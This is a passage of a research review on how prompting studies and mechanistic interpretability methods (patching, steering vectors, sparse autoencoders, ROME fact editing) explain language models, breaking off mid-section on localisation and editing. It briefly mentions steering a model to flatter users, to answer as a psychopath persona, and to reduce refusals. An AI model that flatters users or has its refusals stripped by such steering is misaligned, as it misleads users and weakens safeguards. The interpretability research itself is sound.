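# Open questions in combining prompting and mechanistic methods to explain large language models

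## What do prompting studies and mechanistic methods each reveal about a model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its developers start with random values for the model's parameters, of which there are often billions, and run the network on enormous amounts of text while a training algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. The finished model can translate or write working code using procedures that nobody designed.

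A prompting study varies a model's input text, the prompt, in a planned way and records the outputs without looking inside the model. A mechanistic method reads or alters the model's internal computation to explain an output. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares prompting with behavioural psychology and mechanistic work with neuroscience. Researchers with a copy of a model have more access to it than neuroscientists have to a brain, because they can read all its parameters and record all its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer and token while processing an input. But "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation", as the magazine puts it, and they are not enough to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

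### From tokens to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes weights for that token and every earlier one. The weights add up to one, and the head uses them to mix information from those positions into the current one. In a sentence that begins "The Space Needle is in the city of", a head can carry information about the Space Needle forward to "of", where the model has to predict "Seattle". The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies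 a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. The intermediate numbers are the activations of the MLP's neurons.

Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds to it. Leaving out some normalisation steps, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of mechanistic methods, also do, one layer computes

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

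Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can split the final vector into the contributions of individual heads and MLPs, and much mechanistic work depends on this decomposition.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final position's vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results turns them into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. A prompt changes the vectors that enter the first layer, and potentially everything computed from them, whereas a mechanistic intervention changes something partway through the computation.

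### What the internal tools measure

The mechanistic methods that take the least compute observe a model without intervening on it. One of them, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, to list the tokens that this intermediate state favours. In one application that Zhang and colleagues describe, multilingual models favoured English tokens at a stage in their middle layers, although the task was in another language. The method assumes that a middle layer encodes information in the same coordinates as the last one, which is only roughly true.

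A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations at a given layer. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the property can be decoded from that layer. However, the model may not use the property, and a sufficiently flexible probe may have learned the task itself from its training labels.

Activation patching intervenes. The experimenter copies activations from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. Zhang and colleagues retell the best-known case, a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues on facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the probability of "Seattle" collapsed, and then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring the output of early MLPs at the subject's own tokens brought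 much of the probability back, and so did restoring attention output later on, at the final token. In symbols, the quantity is

ΔF = F(do(o ← õ)) − F(o)

where o is some internal activation, õ is the value the experimenter puts in its place, and F is the output of interest, here the score for "Seattle".

Ablation also replaces a component's activation, but with a less informative value. The experimenter sets the activation to zero, or to its average, and looks at what the model can no longer do. When Tang and colleagues zeroed neurons that were active mainly on Chinese text, for example, the model switched to answering in English. A large loss is good evidence that the component matters, but a small loss is harder to interpret because other parts sometimes change their behaviour and take over the missing component's function, which Quanta calls "emergent self-repair".

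Researchers build a steering vector from two sets of prompts, one that brings out a behaviour and one that brings out its opposite. They average the residual stream over each set at a chosen layer and subtract the second average from the first. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations in a new run pushes the output towards the behaviour, and subtracting it pushes the output away. Steering is also an intervention, and it measures how strongly the output responds when the activations move in one direction. It works well to the extent that the behaviour lies along a single direction that nothing else shares.

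Single neurons tend to be "polysemantic", meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains. Sparse autoencoders are meant to address this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions (typically 16 to 128 times as many as the activations have dimensions), using only a few at once. The training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activity of the dictionary entries. Ideally, each entry, called a feature, then corresponds to one recognisable concept. Researchers can observe which features are active, or intervene by turning a feature up or down. Either way, they are working with an approximation of the activations, so anything the reconstruction misses is also missing from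 the analysis.

All of these concern single components or directions, whereas a circuit is a subset of components and connections said to carry out a whole task. Researchers look for one by cutting connections, or using gradients to estimate the effect of cutting them, and keeping those that matter for the task. A circuit is faithful if it still produces the full model's output when everything outside it is switched off. A different task, score or pair of contrasting inputs can give a different circuit. Zhang and colleagues rate patching, ablation and circuit discovery as providing the strongest evidence about causes, but also as the most resource-intensive methods. They recommend the observational tools mainly for finding candidates to test.

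### Prompting as an experiment

*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025), a position paper from the University of Chicago, argues that prompting can seem amateurish beside mechanistic methods because people confuse prompt engineering with prompt science. Prompt engineering searches for the wording that scores best on a given model, task and dataset, often by brute force, without trying to find out why it works. Prompt science uses a model's inputs to discover and confirm regularities in its outputs, and it has to make claims that could turn out false, such as "Adding *let's think step by step* improves accuracy on mathematics benchmarks." Some of this work is exploratory, trying new prompts to see what happens. The rest consists of prompting studies, which vary the prompt in a structured way to test a hypothesis.

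They go on to argue that prompting is a causal intervention in the same sense as patching. In both cases the experimenter holds the model fixed, changes one thing and compares outputs; with prompting, the thing changed is the input. This seems right, and it means that a well-controlled prompting study can establish that a change of wording caused a change in the answer. But a prompt is a blunt instrument. Rewording a question also changes its length, its tokens and how common the phrasing is in the training data, so "the wording" may stand for any of several causes. (Whether a prompt and a steering vector that produce the same answer do so by the same internal route is a further matter.)

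The usual objection to prompting studies is that small changes to a prompt can change the results, and there is extensive evidence that they do. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models from three families a set of worked examples before each test question and varied only the character that separated the examples. Across thirty separators, accuracy on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, varied by 18 percentage points for the least affected of the three small models and by 29 for the most affected. The problem persists in larger models. Sadrieh's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), cites a study of the Llama 2 chat models in which the spread in performance across prompts was slightly larger for the 70-billion-parameter version than for the 7-billion one, even though average performance was better.

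Some of the brittleness comes from how answers are scored, though. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates each. They scored the answers first with the usual rigid methods, such as comparing the probabilities of the listed options, and then with a language model as judge, which could recognise a correct answer in unexpected words. Switching to the judge reduced the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates on a science test from 0.28 to 0.005. They varied instructions and answer formats but not separators, so it remains unclear how much of the effect Su and colleagues measured would remain if a language model judged the answers.

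A model's average score can stay nearly the same across prompt wordings even when its answers to individual questions change, because a wording that makes the model miss one question can help it get another right. When Hua and colleagues had people check the answers, correctness was the same under all twelve templates for 73% of questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest of the science tests. Sadrieh found something similar in four models, where an average of 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the pairing of a particular phrasing with a particular example. Such variation may be acceptable for comparing models, but it is a serious problem for explaining why a model gave a particular answer, since the answer may depend as much on the wording as on the question.

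Newer models are also more sensitive to wording on some tasks than on others. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026), in *AlienBench*, asked ten models to invent alien creatures and counted how many features departed from those of Earth animals. The scores were sensitive to the wording of the request, so the benchmark averages over six framings. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), by contrast, four models answered 262 reworded questions about what they would attend to first, and their choices showed no statistically reliable shift. Researchers should therefore measure sensitivity to wording for each behaviour before building an explanation on it.

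Holtzman and Tan argue that a model's sensitivity to wording, which is raised as an objection to prompting studies, is useful to experimenters. If a comma changes the answer, that is a fact about the model they can study, perhaps inherited from a regularity in its training text that no human would notice. This argument is persuasive for studies that sample many wordings, but a study that uses only one can't measure the sensitivity, and its result may depend on the wording it chose.

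### Marr's levels and two examples

To explain how prompting and mechanistic work fit together, Holtzman and Tan use the neuroscientist David Marr's proposal that an information-processing system can be understood at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines these levels and illustrates them with bird flight. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be, which for birds is a matter of aerodynamics. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution, such as a pattern of flapping or soaring. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as a bird's muscles, bones and feathers, or a language model's weights and activations. Holtzman and Tan hold that prompting is strongest at the computational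 level and mechanistic work at the implementation level, and that the two meet at the algorithmic level.

The prompting example uses shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". A person who can undo a shift of 13 can presumably undo a shift of 12, as the procedure is the same. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) expected language models to be different, because a system trained to predict internet text should do better on the variants of a task that are common in that text. In a large web corpus, the common shifts are 1, the smallest possible; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 13, which online forums use by convention.

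GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, received 100 encoded sentences for each of the 25 possible shifts. Each prompt stated the shift and included a worked example. The model scored 0.82 on shift 1 and 0.76 on shift 3, but 0.02 on shift 2. It reached at least 0.50 on the three common shifts and stayed below 0.03 on all the others. Difficulty cannot explain this pattern, since no sensible measure would make shift 2 far harder than both 1 and 3. Accuracy was also higher when the decoded text was an ordinary sentence (51%) than when it was an improbable string of words (13%).

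So the study ties the model's errors to the problem it was trained to solve, which is an explanation at the computational level. It leaves open how GPT-4 decodes the messages internally. GPT-4 might have held separate letter-to-letter tables for three shifts, or it might have had a general shifting procedure that was too weak to override its expectations about likely text. Its mistakes were fluent. For example, it decoded a rot-12 message that should have read "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." This hints that GPT-4 strongly favours plausible sentences, but we would expect that under either mechanism. Frequency doesn't fully explain the results either, because rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the corpus and yet GPT-4 did worse on it than on rot-1 or rot-3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training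 data may have differed from the corpus they counted.

Prompting results also depend on the prompt used. In a follow-up, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), GPT-4 again scored zero on most shifts with a standard prompt, but averaged 32% when the prompt led it to write out the decoding step by step. The earlier near-zero scores accurately described how the model did when answering directly, but would have been misleading as a measure of what it could do.

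The mechanistic example is modular addition, or clock arithmetic: add two numbers and, on reaching 113, start again from zero, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with a single layer on 30% of all the possible sums. It quickly memorised them and failed on the rest. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking. By analysing the weights they recovered the procedure it had learned:

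1. The embedding turns the number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), a point on a circle, and does the same for b. The frequency w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k.
2. The attention heads and MLP combine the two points into one for the sum, using the school identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c, the output matrices compute cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum when c is the right answer.
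4. The network does this for five values of k and adds up the results. The waves reinforce one another at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the network as representing numbers as rotations and composing them. The evidence for this is unusually complete. A sum of five cosines, one for each key frequency, accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits. Deleting those five frequencies reduces the network's performance to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improves it.

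This is about as full an explanation as anyone has of a trained network, but the network has only one layer, performs one task and receives each number as a single token. The result does not show how a large language model adds. It does not even show how other small networks do modular addition. Holtzman and Tan mention later work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that some of these networks had learned a different procedure (researchers call the two procedures the "clock" and the "pizza"). Checking answers alone cannot distinguish between two networks that get every sum right, so internal analysis has an advantage here that prompting will struggle to match.

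The methods do not map neatly onto separate levels. Mechanistic work found an algorithm, addition by rotation, in a model's weights, but behavioural experiments can also reach the algorithmic level. Ku and colleagues describe a study in which researchers asked language models to rate the similarity of pairs of musical tones. The ratings fell as the tones moved apart and rose again at the octave, so the best spatial model of them was a helix, as it is for people. The researchers learned this about how the models represent tones without examining their internals. Ku and colleagues add that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation.

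### The proposed division of labour

Holtzman and Tan want a loop in which researchers find a systematic anomaly through prompting, explain it through internal analysis, and use the explanation to decide where to look next, including which new prompts to try. They cite induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it earlier in the text. Researchers characterised these heads after noticing that transformers copy. The grokking result came about in a similar way. Other researchers had already reported the sudden jump in accuracy from the model's behaviour. The internal analysis explained the jump and provided two new measurements, which showed that the rotation procedure had been forming gradually well before accuracy jumped.

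Studies of large models that complete the whole loop, from an anomaly to an explanation to a new prompt based on that explanation, are harder to find. The separator experiment by Su and colleagues comes close. After finding the anomaly, they examined attention on a dictionary lookup task and found that better separators were associated with more attention to the tokens needed for the answer. But attention scores are observational, and they found their recommended remedy, naming the separator in the prompt, by trying prompts rather than by deriving it from the explanation.

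Discoveries can begin with either prompting or mechanistic work. Holtzman and Tan write that interpretability has "largely confirmed hypotheses we've already formulated", while prompting finds capabilities nobody thought to look for. But their own two examples show the reverse. McCoy and colleagues made their prediction before they tested any ciphers, and researchers understood the rotation algorithm only in retrospect, as Sharkey and colleagues note.

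Whether combining prompting and mechanistic methods yields more than using them separately depends on three questions. The most practical is whether researchers who have located the activations that carry a behaviour can change the behaviour by changing those activations, with few side effects, and whether doing so has any advantage over rewriting the prompt. One reason for doubt is that, according to Quanta, researchers can sometimes alter a model's knowledge of a concept by editing one place even when there is strong evidence that the model stores the concept in another.

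Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. The tests could cover every possible input for modular addition, but they cover only a sample of prompts for a language model. Because changing a single separator in a prompt can change the model's behavior, an explanation that holds on one sample may fail on the next. Which tests a claim about a mechanism should pass before anyone relies on it is still an open question.

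The third question is when an explanation is sufficient. The cipher study predicts which shifts will fail without explaining the mechanism. The modular addition study does explain a mechanism, but in a network that has no practical use. A complete record of every calculation in a large model would be perfectly faithful, but no use to a human reader. A sufficient explanation would be detailed enough to be correct about the model and simple enough for people to predict what it will do next. Researchers do not agree on how to recognise one.

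## Do prompts and internal interventions change the same thing?

A researcher can make a model more flattering by telling it to flatter the user or by adding a steering vector to its activations. If both methods change the same internal variable, evidence about one is also evidence about the other. Knowing how many examples a prompt needs to bring out a behaviour would help researchers predict how strongly to steer, and a steering experiment would show which variable the prompt had changed. If the two methods work through different mechanisms, steering still shows what researchers can make the model do, but not what happens inside it when it processes a prompt.

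A prompt and a steering vector might change the same thing in at least three senses. They might lead to the same output, put the model's activations in the same state, or work by the same mechanism, so that later layers use the change in the same way. One of these can hold without another. For example, two paraphrases of an instruction presumably work by the same mechanism, but they don't produce identical activations.

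### Building a steering vector from prompts

The usual steering vector is itself made from prompts, as the difference between two average activations. If D₊ is the set of prompts that bring out a behaviour, D₋ the set that bring out its opposite, and a(x) the activation for prompt x at the chosen layer, the vector is

d = (1/|D₊|) Σ a(x) over D₊ − (1/|D₋|) Σ a(x) over D₋

To steer, the researcher replaces an activation h with h + m·d, where d is the steering direction and m sets the strength. To find a direction for a character trait, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, describe combining each of 20 questions with five instructions that elicit the trait and five that elicit its opposite, one instruction per prompt, which gives 100 prompts of each kind. Both sets contain the same questions, so subtracting one set's average activation from the other's largely cancels the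 effect of the questions and leaves roughly the average effect of the instructions.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) sorts published methods for making steering vectors by whether they take activations from a prompt alone, a prompt with its answer, or an answer alone, and by whether they read the last token or average over all tokens. Two vectors for "flattery" may therefore come from quite different text.

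Researchers have to test whether a steering vector averaged from prompts still has the same effect as those prompts. The average keeps only what the prompts have in common, and researchers usually add it to every token at the same strength, which they find by trial and error.

### Examples as evidence and steering as a prior

The most developed case for a common account comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat a model's behaviour as a matter of how probable it takes some hidden concept to be, for example that it should answer as a narcissist would. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a concept after seeing evidence are the prior log-odds plus a term for the evidence. Worked examples in the prompt supply evidence. Steering adds the same amount whatever the input, which is equivalent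 to changing the prior. Their equation is

log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here o is the odds of the concept, N is the number of examples, m is the steering strength and b is the prior log-odds. The coefficient a converts steering strength into log-odds, and γ is the weight of the evidence. The exponent lets later examples count for less than earlier ones. The probability of the behaviour is 1/(1 + e^(−log o)), an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

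A hypothetical case shows how steering can replace some of the examples in a prompt. Suppose the prior log-odds are −3, a probability of about 5%, and each example adds 0.5, with α = 0 so that all examples count equally. Six examples then bring the log-odds to zero, or even odds. A steering term of 1.5 raises the starting point to −1.5, so three examples are enough. If α were 0.5 instead, reaching even odds would take 36 examples without steering and 9 with it, because each example would add less than the one before.

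Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five sets of 1,000 statements, each set matching a persona such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. The model was given up to 128 examples answered as the persona would, then had to answer yes or no to whether it would say a given statement. The persona's answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the rest, so a general push towards "yes" could not produce the effect. They varied the number of examples and the steering strength together, fitted a, b, γ and α to part of the data, and predicted the results at held-out steering strengths. Predictions and measurements correlated at 0.98. The equation also predicted how many examples it would take to reach even odds at each strength (r = 0.97). The pattern was similar on a task with no persona, where the model had to learn scrambled labels for the sentiment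 of financial news.

The equation fits impressively well, and it implies that near even odds, a few more examples or slightly stronger steering can change the behaviour abruptly. However, it describes averages over many questions, covers only concepts with two values, and breaks down when steering is very strong. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in one model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

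The fit is weaker evidence for a shared internal variable than it looks. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" are the difference between the two logits, so any two interventions that each add a constant amount to that difference will satisfy the equation. Tests on output probabilities therefore can't distinguish interventions that act through a common concept from those that reach the logits by separate routes.

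*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with prompting across types of behaviour. For personality traits, steering had an average trait score of 90.8 and prompting Llama 3.1 8B had 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. The simple version of the account does not explain this second result. The model evidently has some concept of these people, since a prompt brings it out, so raising the prior should have worked. Perhaps a vector can strengthen a general disposition but can't supply the many particular facts that the model can retrieve when a prompt names someone.

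### Why prompting steered better, and what closed the gap

If steering and prompting were interchangeable, they should control a model about equally well. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them on two small open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its response. A language model rated the presence of the concept, the relevance of the response and its fluency, each from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. For prompting, another language model wrote a prompt asking for the concept. For the internal methods, the researchers chose the steering strength on half of the test instructions and scored it on the other half.

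Prompting averaged 0.894, ahead of every other method. Difference-of-means steering averaged 0.239 and sparse autoencoder features 0.165. The best steering vector averaged 0.543 and came from ReFT-r1, a method that trains one direction to both detect and produce a concept. The vectors contained plenty of information about the concepts, since difference of means was slightly better than prompting at detecting whether a text contained a concept (0.942 against 0.929, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

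Part of the gap came from poorly chosen directions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled sparse autoencoder features by matching them to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. Their features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, but less well than prompting. They point out that the comparison favours prompting, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

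Heyman and Vandeputte looked for the rest of the explanation in what prompts do. They had a model write a response under a steering prompt, then ran the same response through the model with and without that prompt. The difference at each token i is the prompt's own intervention:

Δᵢ = hᵢ(with prompt) − hᵢ(without prompt)

Ordinary steering assumes that a prompt changes the activations by the same vector at every token. When Llama-3.2-3B was prompted to be sycophantic, the change was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. The researchers therefore trained an intervention that keeps a fixed direction at each layer but computes its strength from the current token's activation. The training minimises the distance between the resulting activations and those under the prompt. The table compares the intervention's AxBench scores at layer 20 with those of earlier methods, including HyperSteer,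 which uses a second network to generate an intervention from a written instruction.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Token-specific imitation of prompts, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Internal methods can now match or beat AxBench's prompts, though the margin on the larger model is small and the gain on the smaller one came with less relevant answers. The prompting baseline seems reliable, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reran it on Gemma-2-9B and got 1.079. The other scores depend heavily on tuning. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026) reported 0.914 for LoRA on Gemma-2-2B, where Wu and colleagues had found about 0.64. The two studies chose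 their settings differently, but such a large gap for nominally the same method is a reason not to read much into small differences in rank.

Acting at every layer and learning from the prompt's activations apparently matter at least as much as varying an intervention's strength by token. On character traits in Llama-3.2-3B, at equal coherence, a difference-of-means vector at one layer scored 28.9 and prompting scored 91.5. The token-specific method scored 66.8 at one layer and 92.5 at all layers. A constant vector at every layer, trained on the same objective of imitating the prompt, scored 95.8.

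Prompting also works better than steering when an instruction is detailed. On a test of formatting instructions, Gemma-2-9B complied 85.7% of the time when prompted and at most 71.9% when steered. Some of those instructions include a value, such as the number of sections to write, which a single vector for "multiple sections" cannot specify. With prompting and steering together, the model complied 93.1% of the time.

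### What a prompt does to the activations

Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how closely each kind of steering reproduces the prompt's activations. On their error scale, 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no better than leaving the model unsteered. Constant steering at one layer scored above 1 at that layer, so it moved the activations further from the prompted ones. In later layers the error fell below 1, which suggests that the rest of the network partly corrects the disturbance. The token-specific method did much better, and from layer 10 onwards it matched the original prompt's activations more closely than a paraphrase of the prompt did. A paraphrase is the right standard for this comparison, though few other comparisons use one.

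Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, asked what shape the change has. They gave a model the same stories under two prompts, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?", and recorded the activation at the last input token for each story. They then fitted a series of increasingly flexible maps from the first set of activations to the second:

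1. A translation adds the same vector to every point.
2. A rigid map with uniform scaling can also rotate or reflect the whole cloud of points and change its size.
3. An axis-scaled map can also stretch each axis by a different amount.
4. An affine map allows any linear mixing of dimensions, plus a shift.
5. A nonlinear map, here a small neural network, can bend the cloud as well.

Translation, the operation that ordinary steering performs, accounted for the largest share of the change across three language models, three vision-language models and six datasets. But a translation moves every story by the same amount, so the distances between them stay the same. The emotion prompt brings stories that express the same emotion closer together, which a translation cannot do at the layer where it acts. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte replaced the activation at a single layer with its mapped version,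 the affine map was the least flexible one that nearly recovered this grouping. Translation alone changed the model's answers substantially, and more flexible maps brought them closer to the answers under the second prompt.

So a steering vector may capture the part of a prompt's effect that is the same for all inputs but miss the part that reorganises them. Later layers could still produce some of that reorganisation from a shifted input. The evidence covers only instructions without examples, so it is not a direct test of the many-example prompts in the Bayesian account.

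In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) make a stronger claim that prompting and steering differ. A model with a limited context window can receive only finitely many prompts, so prompts can produce only finitely many points in a continuous space of activations. Under standard assumptions about the network, they prove that a steered activation almost surely matches none of these points, even when the steering vector is a difference of means from the model's own activations. They also compared two ways of reducing refusal in Llama-3.2-1B: steering, and prompts containing up to 64 examples of compliance. With more examples, the model's behaviour came to resemble the steered behaviour, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. They conclude that the Bayesian unification does not hold for the model's internal computation.

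The theorem is correct, but it rules out only an exact match between activations. The result it builds on implies that any two different prompts also almost surely produce different activations, which doesn't show that paraphrases work by different mechanisms. The theorem leaves open whether some prompt comes close to the steered state. The distance measurement is more informative, but it counts every difference between the two runs, and adding 64 examples changes much more than the tendency to refuse. A fairer test would measure distance only along the directions that affect the behaviour.

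### Does the model compute from the edited value?

Whether a prompt and an internal intervention share a mechanism depends on how later layers use the change each one makes. Similar activations are neither necessary nor quite sufficient. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a task to check how later layers use a change in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. At the token where the model had written this bit, they edited the activation to encode the opposite value and left the visible text unchanged.

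If the model computes from that activation, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so on 80% of test items under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for control edits of equal rank elsewhere in the activation. When the researchers changed the next move, the output changed to match. The edit therefore gave the model a state to compute from, rather than just pushing it towards a particular answer.

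They then asked whether ordinary steering does anything similar, using function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. The tasks were changing verbs from present to past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. Each run began with a prompt whose example answers were shuffled, so that it no longer demonstrated the task. If the vector recreates the state that correct examples produce, copying the real activation from a correct prompt into the same layer should restore the task. The vector should also work when it is the same size as the natural difference between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts.

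Copying the correct activations at a single layer had almost no effect, and neither did adding the vector at its natural size. On a scale where 1 is the gain from copying the correct activations at that layer and every later one, copying at the single layer scored 0.014 in Qwen and −0.015 in Llama, and the vector scored 0.007 and 0.017. At the strengths that worked, the vector scored 0.54 in Qwen and 0.82 in Llama, but it was 77 and 26 times the size of the median natural change. In Llama only the right vector worked at that size, while in Qwen other structured directions, including another task's vector, worked at least as well.

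This is the best evidence so far that steering can produce the right answer without recreating the state that a prompt produces. But it comes from one task and one layer in each model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there. The single copied activation may also have failed because of how prompts work, more than because of a limit of steering. The shuffled examples stay in the context, where later layers can read them again, so one correct activation has to compete with them. A real prompt can keep supplying information at every layer.

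Adding a prompt token changes the weighted average that an attention head outputs. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, altering the activation of an existing token can produce exactly the same output, because it changes both the token's weight and the information it contributes. The proof covers attention at one layer with the other activations held fixed. The same alteration becomes less accurate as the token attending to the others changes, and in tests on OLMo 3 7B, longer prompts were generally harder to match.

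This result led Zhu and Zhu to a method they call prefix steering, which steers only the last prompt token, or five tokens starting there. Across four models and five tasks, it often kept much of the control that comes from steering every token, with less damage to general ability. It could even affect the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning. So steering, like a prompt, can act at the start and have lasting effects, though it is unclear how they last. The edit may change an internal state that persists, or it may change only the first few words, which then become part of the context and guide the rest. In the second case, the edit would influence later text mostly as an ordinary prompt does. Zhu and Zhu say that their experiments do not distinguish the two, and they do not claim that steering and prompting are equivalent when a model generates freely.

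### Which claims of equivalence survive

The claim about outputs holds only within limits. For general dispositions, and within a moderate range of steering strengths, steering and prompt examples substitute for each other so regularly that one equation predicts the effects of both. The claim fails for behaviours that need specific content, such as imitating a public figure.

Whether prompting and steering change activations in the same way depends on the kind of steering. Adding a constant vector at one layer does not reproduce the activations that a prompt produces, although a constant shift is the largest single part of a prompt's effect. An intervention trained to imitate a prompt can match that effect more closely than a paraphrase of the prompt does. The two are then equivalent for practical purposes, but this results from the training, so it is not evidence that steering vectors in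 general change activations the way prompts do.

Nobody has yet shown that a prompt and an ordinary steering vector work by the same mechanism on a natural task. As the state-tracking experiment shows, the evidence would have to be an edit of natural size, made at a place the prompt also changes, with effects that depend on what the model has to do next. Researchers can use a steering result that doesn't meet this standard to predict what a model will output under similar steering, but they need separate evidence before using it to explain how the model responds to a prompt.

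## Does knowing where a behaviour is located tell us where to change it?

Changing a behaviour from inside a model requires choosing where to intervene. Even a small model such as Alpaca-7B has 1,024 attention heads, and testing interventions on all of them takes a lot of compute. Researchers therefore tend to first find the components that produce the behaviour (localisation) and then intervene on them. This assumes that localisation predicts controllability, which is how reliably an intervention changes the behaviour as intended and how few side effects it has.

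Many researchers also reason in the other direction. If editing a component changes the behaviour as expected, they take this as evidence that they located the behaviour correctly. There is now experimental evidence against both inferences.

### Causal tracing and fact editing

The standard example of the two-step approach is the 2022 work by Meng and colleagues on facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They split each fact into a subject s ("The Space Needle"), a relation r ("is in the city of") and an object o ("Seattle"). Their localisation method, causal tracing, is the form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject's tokens and then restores the original activations one place at a time. In the Space Needle example, the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If v(t,ℓ) is the original activation at token t and layer ℓ, the tracing effect is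 the amount of probability that returns when the experimenter restores it and lets the remaining layers compute as usual:

Tracing effect = p(o | s_noise, r, v(t,ℓ)) − p(o | s_noise, r)

In practice, researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once. On average across many facts, restoring MLP outputs had the largest effect in the early-to-middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

Meng and colleagues then edited the model there, with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). An MLP ends by multiplying its neurons' activations by a matrix W. ROME treats this matrix as a memory that maps keys to values, where the key k is the pattern of neuron activations at the subject's last token and the value is the MLP's output. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first searches for an output v* that leads the later layers to predict "Paris". It then replaces W with

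W′ = W + abᵀ, chosen so that W′k = v*

The term abᵀ is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, which gives a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind of change to a matrix. ROME chooses the row using statistics about the keys of many other subjects, so that the outputs for those subjects change as little as possible. The edits worked very well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

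### Tracing results did not predict editing success

The averages left open whether tracing works for individual facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, already completed correctly. They traced each fact, then used ROME to replace it with a false one at each of nine layers in turn. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

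Rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

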